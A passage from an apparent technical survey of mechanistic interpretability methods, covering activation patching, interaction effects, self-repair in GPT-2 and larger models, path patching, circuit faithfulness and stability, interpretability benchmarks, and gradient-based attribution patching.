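| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A positive interaction means the component has a larger effect when the rest of the model is in its clean state. A negative interaction means it has a smaller effect in that state, for example because other components already perform the same function.

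The gap between the clean and corrupted runs is the sum of the PIE, the INT and the effect of changing everything except the component (Y_noised − Y_corrupted). For the AND circuit, this sum is 0 + 1 + 0, so the entire effect is interaction. For the OR circuit, it is 1 − 1 + 1. We can't state A's share of the behaviour in either circuit without mentioning B.

Measuring the interaction takes fairly little compute. All components share the same clean and corrupted runs, so each component needs only one more patched run. The heads of GPT-2 small need 288 patched runs per prompt pair instead of 144.

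### Why every component has a bypass

A patch replaces only part of what the later layers receive. The residual stream also carries the outputs of earlier layers and of the other heads in the same layer, which reach the later layers without passing through the patched head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this route the head's bypass. An MLP layer also has a bypass, because the stream it reads from continues past it.

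Let h be the component's clean output and r everything that the bypass carries in the clean run, and let h′ and r′ be their corrupted values. The later layers receive the sum of the two and turn it into the output measure through some function Ψ. The interaction effect is then

INT = [Ψ(r + h) − Ψ(r + h′)] − [Ψ(r′ + h) − Ψ(r′ + h′)].

Both brackets measure the effect of the same step, from h′ to h, but from different starting points. If Ψ is linear (or linear plus a constant), the starting point makes no difference and the interaction is zero. If Ψ is curved, the effect of the step can differ in size, or even in sign, between the two starting points.

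Suppose Ψ(z) = z², with single numbers in place of vectors, and r′ + h′ = 0. Between the two prompts, the component's output changes by 2 and the bypass changes by 3. The effect of denoising is 2² − 0² = 4, and the effect of noising is 5² − 3² = 16. The interaction is 12, the product of the two changes and the second derivative of z² (2 × 3 × 2).

For vectors, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

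|INT| ≤ ‖h − h′‖ · ‖r − r′‖ · K,

where the first two factors are the lengths of the two changes, and K is the greatest curvature of Ψ over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. So the interaction must be small if the two prompts barely change the component or its bypass, or if the later layers are close to linear over that range. The converse doesn't hold, since a large change can still have a small interaction. When they moved the activations of six heads gradually from clean to corrupted values, the size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

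This result also matters for benchmarks. Some use Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, because the correct circuit is known in advance. Tracr gives each variable of the program its own subspace of the residual stream, so a patch usually has nothing to interact with. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such programs and found essentially no interaction anywhere in 99 of them. A method that ranks components well in these models may still fail in a trained model.

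### How far the two rankings diverge

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in a model by noising and again by denoising, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. It was 0.919 for indirect object sentences whose corrupted version swaps the two names, and 0.603 for a gender bias task. It fell to 0.513 for completing a year range and to 0.509 for indirect object sentences whose corrupted version has three unrelated names.

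On the last two tasks, the correlation was even lower in larger models, at 0.15 for indirect object sentences in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for year ranges in GPT-2 XL. The rankings agreed better when the two prompts were closer, as the bound would suggest. The bound also explains why Vig and colleagues had found that noising and denoising gave nearly the same scores in a gender bias experiment. They assumed that interactions were absent, but their prompts differed by only one pronoun.

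However, choosing very similar prompts doesn't solve this problem. Swapping only the names makes the experiment miss the heads that detect the repeated name, so the two scores agree partly because the experiment tests less.

### Which heads each score hides

The scores of individual heads contain information that a single ranking would miss. Each score below is an average over 1,000 prompt pairs, in units of logit difference. The corrupted prompt in each pair has three unrelated names. Each head's rank among all 144 is in brackets.

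| Head | Group | Denoising (PIE) | Noising (NIE) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
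| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

Head 9.9 scores low under noising because the other name movers still write "Mary" in the clean run when 9.9 does not, and later components adjust to compensate. Noising head 9.6, another of the three name movers, even improves the model's performance, so a researcher who used only noising would count it among the model's most harmful heads.

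Conversely, head 8.6 ranks first by noising but 133rd by denoising, because directing the name movers' attention has little effect when "Mary" is missing from the prompt.

Noising misses some groups of heads, and denoising misses others. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising. Denoising misses nearly all the heads that detect the repeated name. The denoising score measures only a component's effect in a run on the corrupted prompt, so calling it "pure" might wrongly suggest that it is the component's true effect, with the interaction removed.

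Nor does the sign of the interaction reveal what a head does. It is positive for induction head 5.5, which helps with the task, and for negative name mover 10.7, which harms performance under both experiments. The two scores together narrow down the possibilities:

| Noising | Denoising | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The head contributes in much the same way whatever the state of the rest of the model |
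| High | Low | The head needs other components in their clean state, as in an AND circuit |
| Low | High | Other components do the same work or compensate for the loss |
| Low | Low | The head is irrelevant, doesn't respond to this prompt pair, or is a dormant backup |

All these scores are averages, and the effects vary a lot between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs was larger than the average effect.

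### Backup heads and self-repair

A low noising score can also mean that the model compensated for the patch. Wang and colleagues removed the three name mover heads from GPT-2 small and found that other heads took over part of their work. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect again. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so their response helps preserve the behaviour.

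Researchers call such compensation self-repair. A head's direct effect is the part of the right answer's logit that comes straight from the head's output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in that logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

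In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In most layers and for most prompts, the total effect of the replacement was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since the replacement may also disrupt later layers.

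When an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the model's top answer lowered it less. For the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. This compensation was also quite regular in the middle layers, and at layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit on the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation.

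A repair of 70% would turn a direct effect of 1.0 into a measured effect of 0.3, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider usually large enough to detect. But repair can still change the ranking of components, since one with a direct effect of 0.4 and no repair would rank above this one. Rushing and Nanda expect the most important components to remain visible, because a few components matter far more than the rest, but they warn that self-repair could lead researchers to wrongly include or exclude borderline ones.

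Their own experiments found that self-repair was less regular. They ablated single heads on ordinary text, in models up to Llama-7B, and looked at the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head.

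Part of the repair needs no other head or neuron at all. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. A head with a large direct effect tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream and gives a smaller factor S′. For a head in the last layer with nothing but this normalisation after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect.

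Suppose the logit was 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head's contribution then lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5, because the smaller divisor adds 0.2 to the original logit but also scales the lost contribution up to 0.51. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure rough. They capped each token's share between 0 and 100% to keep extreme values from distorting the estimate.

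The size of this effect depends on how one removes the head. Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation can change the length of the stream especially strongly, which is another reason to avoid it.

Other repair comes from components that normally cancel part of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes this subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8 in over 40% of the cases examined. In Pythia-160M, the neurons responsible for most of the repair differed from prompt to prompt.

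The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the logit of a name that the model is already about to predict, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are removed. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), these two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair that occurs after the name movers are removed.

It is unclear why models repair damage that doesn't occur in normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads may be able to do the same job, and that the first to do it changes the residual stream so that the others no longer respond. In support, they report that the backup heads start copying names when they receive the stream that the name movers normally read. But they note that previous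 token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, so the explanation can't apply to every head.

### Does a backup switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating "backup" components are already at work in the undamaged model, rather than idle until another component fails. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters matched pairs of true and false statements. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict.

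The experiment changed these neurons' activations in steps instead of deleting the neurons. A dose λ of 1 keeps an activation at its normal value, −1 sets it to its value for the matched statement with the opposite verdict, and 0 sets it halfway between the two. E(λ) is the contribution to the verdict of a later component, usually a single neuron, measured at each step. If the later component switches on only when the signal is lost, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. If it responds in proportion to the signal, its contribution should follow a straight line, E(λ) = b + γλ.

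Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these contributed more as the signal fell. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variance at held-out doses, depending on the model. Seven of the ten heads tested from the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small followed the same law, all seven with a negative slope.

These results count against a sudden switch. They are weaker evidence against backups in a looser sense, because a head that already helps a little and helps more as the signal weakens also has a negative slope. The additional doses lay between or close to the fitted ones, so other smooth curves might fit equally well. Ahmad and colleagues also used a single task and selected the components for their connection with words for truth and falsity. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less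 than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. This is perhaps because deleting a head shortens the residual stream vector, which swapping a neuron's value doesn't necessarily do.

Not all the backup heads in GPT-2 small respond when the name movers are ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised each backup head with the name movers intact and again with them ablated. The effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from harming performance (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). But the effect changed by at most 0.02 for heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, which are three of the four that most resemble name movers. All three have negative interactions, so a negative interaction alone doesn't show that a head replaces the name movers.

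A completely dormant backup head would be harder to find. Gong and colleagues prove that such a head can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the undamaged model as an irrelevant head, so no score based on these quantities could distinguish the two. Their method removes a known set of components and ranks the remaining heads by how much their ablation effects grow.

They judged this ranking by the probability that it places a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head. This probability was 94%, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the undamaged model. It fell to 40% when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method depends on already knowing which components to remove.

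### Self-repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared self-repair in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the same data in the same order. Using indirect object sentences, they zeroed the heads that copy the right name. They divided the repair among heads that suppress the right name less, changes in all other components, and normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, which they studied separately, removing ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from weaker suppression, 0.51 from other components and 0.14 from normalisation.

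The Pythia models can be compared at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 to the logit difference. The smallest model recovered about 0.55, so it ended slightly above its original score. The largest recovered only about 0.12, which left a loss of 0.38. One reason is that the largest model normally suppresses the right name by only 0.2 logits, compared with about 1.1 in the smallest, so it has less suppression to release.

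The largest model still has heads that compensate. When Gupta and colleagues kept the most responsive ones at their original outputs, the loss grew by about 0.30 logits. But the net response of all the remaining attention heads, excluding the suppressing ones, was only 0.07. They suggest that responses in opposite directions may partly cancel, but have not tested this.

The amount of repair doesn't depend on model size alone. In a separate test, Pythia-6.9B restored about a third of a 0.83-logit loss, whereas McGrath and colleagues found that a model of similar size restored about 70% of the loss when they ablated whole layers on factual prompts. A researcher therefore can't apply a standard correction to noising scores, but she can compare a head's direct effect with the loss from ablating it. She can also repeat the ablation with the normalisation factor held fixed to see how much of the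 repair comes from rescaling.

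## Testing groups of components and the paths between them

Patching heads one at a time produces a ranked list. To turn the list into a circuit, a researcher has to find which heads send information to which others, then test whether the chosen heads produce the behaviour together. Individual scores are a poor guide to how a group behaves, and the result of a group test depends heavily on how the researcher runs it.

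### Patching one path at a time

Every later component can read a head's output from the residual stream, so patching a head changes the input of all of them. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in their study of indirect objects, changes the input of only one. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) developed it into a formal way of stating where in a model a behaviour is located. To test the path from head A to a later head B, a researcher does the following:

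1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and cache the activations of both runs.
2. Run the clean prompt again with A's output set to its corrupted value and all other heads held at their clean values. Record the input that reaches B.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, give B the recorded input, let the later layers compute as usual, and measure the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers recompute in step 2, so what they call a direct path between two heads may run through MLPs.

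Path patching can distinguish a component that passes a signal on from one that only amplifies it. Suppose component A and a later component B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If B passes the signal on, its output is a copy of A's, and the model's score might be 2B. If B only amplifies the signal, its output depends on some other part of the prompt, and the score might be A × (1 + B).

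| What the researcher noises | Score if B passes the signal on | Score if B only amplifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| The path from A to B | 0 | 2 |
| The path from A straight to the output | 2 | 0 |

Component B may pass on a signal from component A, or it may affect the output independently of A. Noising B lowers the score in both cases, so this test doesn't distinguish them. Noising the path from A to B lowers the score only if B passes on A's signal.

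Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. They patched the direct path from each head to the logits and found the name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which lowered the logit difference when corrupted, and the two negative name movers, which raised it. They then looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary". A head attends to earlier positions whose key vectors match the query vector at the current position, and copies value vectors from those positions. Patching paths into the name movers' queries identified the four S-inhibition heads. Patching paths into those heads' values identified the duplicate token and induction heads, and patching paths into the induction heads' keys identified the previous token heads.

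To find out what the S-inhibition heads pass on, Wang and colleagues also patched the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that altered the signal about where the first "John" stands. The logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, it fell less than 8% as much. These early heads therefore mainly send the position of the repeated name, which the S-inhibition heads relay.

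### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the finished circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with its average output on sentences with three unrelated names. They also replaced the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit doesn't use them. Let F(X) be the average logit difference when only the set X is left intact, M the whole model and C the circuit, and let X∖K stand for X without the heads in K. They proposed three criteria:

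- Faithfulness: the circuit performs about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: the two stay similar when both lose the same heads, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit.
- Minimality: every head v in the circuit matters in some situation, so there is a set K for which removing v as well as K changes F by a large amount.

The 26 heads reached a logit difference within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, or 87% of its performance. But a circuit can be faithful and still leave out much of what the model uses. If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and either is enough, one of them alone is perfectly faithful. A completeness test detects the omission because removing that circuit leaves the full model M with a working copy, while the proposed circuit C has nothing left.

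Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers. Its gap to the model was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so a researcher judging by faithfulness alone would have preferred it. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that it was incomplete, while the full 26-head circuit passed these checks. However, a search that picked heads one by one to maximise the discrepancy found sets with a gap of up to 3.09 for the full circuit, so it isn't complete either. The full circuit passed only a weak test of minimality, in which each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for a suitable K.

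### Why single scores do not predict a joint patch

In the previous section, the interaction effect measured how one component's effect depends on the rest of the model. Patching several components together adds interactions among the patched components themselves. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these cross-interactions. If E(S) is the fall in logit difference from noising a set S, then for any two heads or groups A and B,

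E(A and B) = E(A) + E(B) + xINT(A, B).

If the behaviour needs both A and B, noising either one removes it and noising both does no further damage, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If either A or B is enough, noising one has no effect but noising both removes the behaviour, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. (These signs are the reverse of those for a single component's interaction effect.) For a larger set, the formula has one interaction term for every subset with at least two members, which is about 67 million terms for a set of 26 heads.

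The indirect object circuit shows how large these terms can be. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated heads in GPT-2 small by replacing their activations with those from a prompt with three unrelated names. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44, so the cross-interaction between the two groups was −2.52. The other heads help the model when the circuit is intact, but once the circuit is ablated, ablating them too raises the logit difference by 1.08, which means that they had been pushing the model towards the wrong name.

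Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) had found something similar in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, when they removed connections instead of heads. Knocking out the whole model did less harm than knocking out the circuit, both in identifying indirect objects and in completing a year range. The effect disappeared when they used zero ablation. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore weak evidence that the circuit is the right one.

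Cross-interactions can also make a group's effect larger than the sum of its members' effects. On the year task, ablating MLP 1 of GPT-2 small lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, because each MLP partly makes up for the loss of the other.

All 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head had a negative cross-interaction, which is expected if the S-inhibition heads pass on the earlier heads' output. The negative name movers also depend on the S-inhibition heads, but these cross-interactions are positive because the negative name movers have a harmful effect. For example, removing S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm done by negative name mover 10.7, from 1.25 to 0.62.

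Some of the heads labelled as backups become more useful once the name movers are ablated, while the others work alongside the name movers without replacing them. Testing heads in pairs does not always show which kind a head is. Ablating name mover 9.9 alone changed the effect of head 11.2 by only 0.01, but ablating all three name movers changed it by 0.60.

### How the ablation method changes the verdict

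A circuit's faithfulness score depends on what replaces the activations outside it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The differences included whether the studies ablated components or the connections between them, which values they inserted, and whether they distinguished token positions.

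Miller and colleagues varied these choices for the indirect object circuit. Scores were lower when they inserted activations from individual corrupted prompts instead of averages, and when they ablated at all token positions instead of respecting the positions that the circuit specifies. Scores were higher when they kept only the specific connections in the circuit instead of whole heads. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%. This means the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it also failed to reproduce the model's behaviour.

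*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared keeping only a circuit's own connections with keeping every connection that leaves its components. Keeping every outgoing connection raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. When a method outputs a list of connections, the researcher should therefore test exactly those connections.

The score also depends on whether we average the logit differences before dividing or average the percentages afterwards. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%, but averaging the two percentages gives 288%. Miller and colleagues also got much higher scores on the real circuit by averaging percentages, and on a few prompts the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but differs from it on many individual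 prompts.

Some of these choices have no correct answer, because the ablation partly defines the task. In mean ablation, the average activations from sentences with other names still carry the information that the next word should be a name. Zero ablation therefore suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever determines that, and mean ablation suits one who takes it for granted and wants to know how the model chooses between the names.

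Shi and colleagues ran three statistical tests on six published circuits. They tested whether the circuit and the model outperform each other equally often, whether removing the circuit removes all information about the model's performance, and whether every connection in the circuit matters more than one from a randomly added path. Two circuits hard-coded into artificial transformers passed all three tests. A circuit for repeated sequences passed the last two, one for completing Python documentation passed only the last, and the circuits for indirect objects and year ranges passed none. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit and 50% of those in the year circuit with little loss of faithfulness. Despite failing all three tests, both circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections.

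### How circuits vary with prompts and samples

The prompts can also reveal behaviour that the proposed algorithm doesn't cover. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the Mary and John example makes both names occur twice, so a rule that discards repeated names has nothing left to output. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small was still right on most such prompts, but it gave the wrong name a higher probability on 23% of them, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John". In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on variants that break the rule's assumptions and concluded that circuits may be more flexible and general than researchers had thought.

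Circuits also change when a researcher draws a new sample of the same kind of prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this mostly with EAP-IG, a method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. They first computed exact patching scores for GPT-2 small. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's score was typically about half its mean. With EAP, the simpler method that EAP-IG builds on, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

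Méloux and colleagues then resampled the prompts 100 times and extracted a new circuit each time with EAP-IG. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of shared connections divided by the number that occur in either circuit. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average index of 0.80. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

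Settings that seem like technical details had an even larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, five search configurations produced year-range circuits that disagreed with the model on 20% of prompts, but their overlap with the median circuit ranged from 0.09 to 0.57. For indirect objects, the circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of prompts, so instability among them is weak evidence of how stable a faithful circuit would be.

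Part of the variation comes from mixing dissimilar prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different sentence templates activate different circuits and recommended searching each template separately. Its gradient method was at least as stable as EAP-IG under resampling and about as faithful. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analytic choices for one model and one task. The resulting circuits scored 0.27 for instability, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size, so the search finds some consistent structure.

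Components that recur across a task's prompts may still have little to do with that task in particular. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracted circuits for six tasks in five models with EAP-IG. In a typical prompt's circuit, 89% of the heads and MLP layers recurred across the task's prompts. But ablating a different task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP layers. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but only about 4% of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit recurred across the task's prompts. Researchers should therefore also test how ablating a circuit affects unrelated tasks before attributing a particular behaviour to it.

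### Several circuits for one behaviour

Some of this variation might remain even with unlimited data, if more than one circuit fits the behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every possible circuit. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two mostly different circuits in GPT-2 that solve the indirect object task. They trained a mask to select connections that solve the task when all others are set to zero, then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. Both circuits always preferred the right name. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, while two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues also found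 a circuit of three connections, and could find another good circuit after excluding any one of the three.

They conclude that the model normally contains many mechanisms for the task, each sufficient on its own. This is uncertain, because removing the first circuit cut accuracy to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though over 90% of the second circuit's connections remained. Either the few shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive. If the second explanation is right, the search has found connections that can do the task in an unusual state, which is weaker evidence about what the intact model does.

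*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes much of the structural difference between its circuits to connections that the search could keep or drop with little effect on performance. It compares 75 circuits from five Pythia models copying sequences of common or rare tokens. The circuits for common and rare tokens differed in structure, but each kind also worked on the other kind of token. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. As a check, the same procedure did detect a difference in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules.

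The number of alternative circuits may depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of pretrained models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The paper also found that zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

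### Benchmarks

Researchers can test search methods on transformers whose circuits are known in advance, such as those Tracr compiles from programs. InterpBench trains transformers to implement such programs, so that their weights look more like those of ordinary trained models.

Even when Tracr compiles a model from a known program, which components count as part of the circuit depends on the ablation. One Tracr model computes what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. A connection from the input to an attention head supplies only token positions, which are the same for every prompt. The connection is therefore part of the circuit under zero ablation, which removes the positions, but not when its value is replaced with the identical value from another prompt. An earlier benchmark used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer but scored three methods that rely on replacing values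 with those from another prompt. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same ablation as the methods, all three recovered it perfectly.

Perfect scores suggest that compiled models are too easy a test. Because Tracr stores each variable separately, most of the programs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined had essentially no interaction effects. Even in the other programs, interactions were absent in nearly half the cases where a patch changed the output. Interactions can arise only when an operation combines the patched variable with another that differs between the prompts, for example by comparing two counts. A method tested on compiled models therefore rarely has to handle heads like name mover 9.9, whose rank depends on the direction of patching.

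The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, scores circuits in ordinary language models without assuming a known correct circuit. The method being tested ranks the connections or components, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness f(k) of the circuit that keeps the top fraction k. It reports two scores. CPR is the area under f(k), so higher is better. CMD is the area between f(k) and 1, so lower is better, and it also penalises circuits that outperform the full model.

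When MIB appeared, a version of EAP-IG had the best average performance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most effective approaches in a shared task later that year combined several methods or filtered out components whose contributions were unstable. The system in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) combined two strategies, averaging the results of several gradient-based methods and training a mask over the connections that started from another method's results. It had the highest CPR and the lowest CMD on both the public and the private leaderboard. The leaderboard has stayed open, so later entries may have changed the order.

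A high rank on MIB means a method finds small circuits that behave like the model. If Chen and colleagues are right, very different circuits could score equally well. MIB also doesn't test whether anyone understands what the selected components do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for explaining what components do, built on InterpBench, where each component's role is known.

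## Approximating patching with gradients in large models

Exact patching needs a separate run for every patch, which is practical for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. But *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B. Researchers working at this scale usually first estimate all the effects with gradients, which is called attribution patching, and then patch only the most promising components. The estimates take little compute, but some are badly wrong.

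### Estimating every patch at once

Let a be a component's activation in the run that would receive the patch, and let δ be the change that the patch would make to it. With the prompt fixed, the output measure M, such as the logit difference, is a function of this activation, so the exact effect of the patch is M(a + δ) − M(a). The gradient ∇M lists how fast M changes with each coordinate of the activation. For a small δ, it gives a first-order Taylor estimate of the effect:

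M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ.

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds this gradient for every activation in the model in a single backward pass. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, turns this into a three-step procedure:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and cache all activations.
2. Run one backward pass from the output measure in the run that would receive the patch, and cache the gradients.
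3. For each component, take the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the two activations.

If patching would change a head's output from (1, 2) to (3, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.2), the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. The gradient comes from the corrupted run when estimating denoising and from the clean run when estimating noising. Nanda puts the speedup at about 30,000 times for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

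The estimates are also additive, so an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores over token positions. Exact patching scores generally aren't additive, because they also include interaction effects.

### Where the straight line fails

Attribution patching follows the tangent at the starting point, so its estimate is wrong when the output curves between a and a + δ. This often happens in attention. If only one key changes, the attention weight on that token is a sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), of how well the key matches the query. Suppose a patch moves z from −6 to 6. The weight rises from 0.0025 to 0.9975, a true effect of about 0.995. But the slope at −6 is only 0.0025, so the estimated effect over a distance of 12 is 0.03. The head therefore gets a score close to zero, even though the patch shifts almost all of its attention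 to this token. Patching in the opposite direction doesn't help, because the sigmoid is just as flat at 6.

A patch from 0 to 6 produces the opposite error. The slope at 0 is 0.25, so the estimate is 1.5, three times the true effect of 0.5. Nanda considers overestimates much less harmful than underestimates. Running exact patches on the shortlisted components will show which ones are unimportant, but it won't recover important components that were left off the shortlist.

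Nanda compared the estimates with exact patching on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for head outputs and most layer outputs, but badly for the first MLP layer and the whole residual stream. One reason for the poor agreement is the normalisation step that rescales the stream before each layer. Suppose the stream is (1, 0), a patch replaces it with (0, 1), and the output measure is the first normalised coordinate minus the second. The measure falls from 1 to −1, so the true effect is −2. Stretching or shrinking the stream doesn't change its normalised value, so the gradient is zero along the stream's current direction. The estimate therefore includes the increase in the second coordinate but omits the decrease in the first, which gives −1. Treating the scaling factor as a constant gives the correct −2 in this example, and Nanda suggests doing so if the model doesn't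 use normalisation for computation.

How well the estimates work for the residual stream also depends on the model. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered the instructions given to two robot-control models and patched the residual stream in the part of each model that generates movements. Attribution patching closely tracked exact patching in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5.

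The gradient approximation can fail completely with some output measures. The KL divergence from the clean predictions is at its minimum in the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and every component scores zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) avoids this problem by using measures such as the logit difference.

### Repairing attention and cancellation errors

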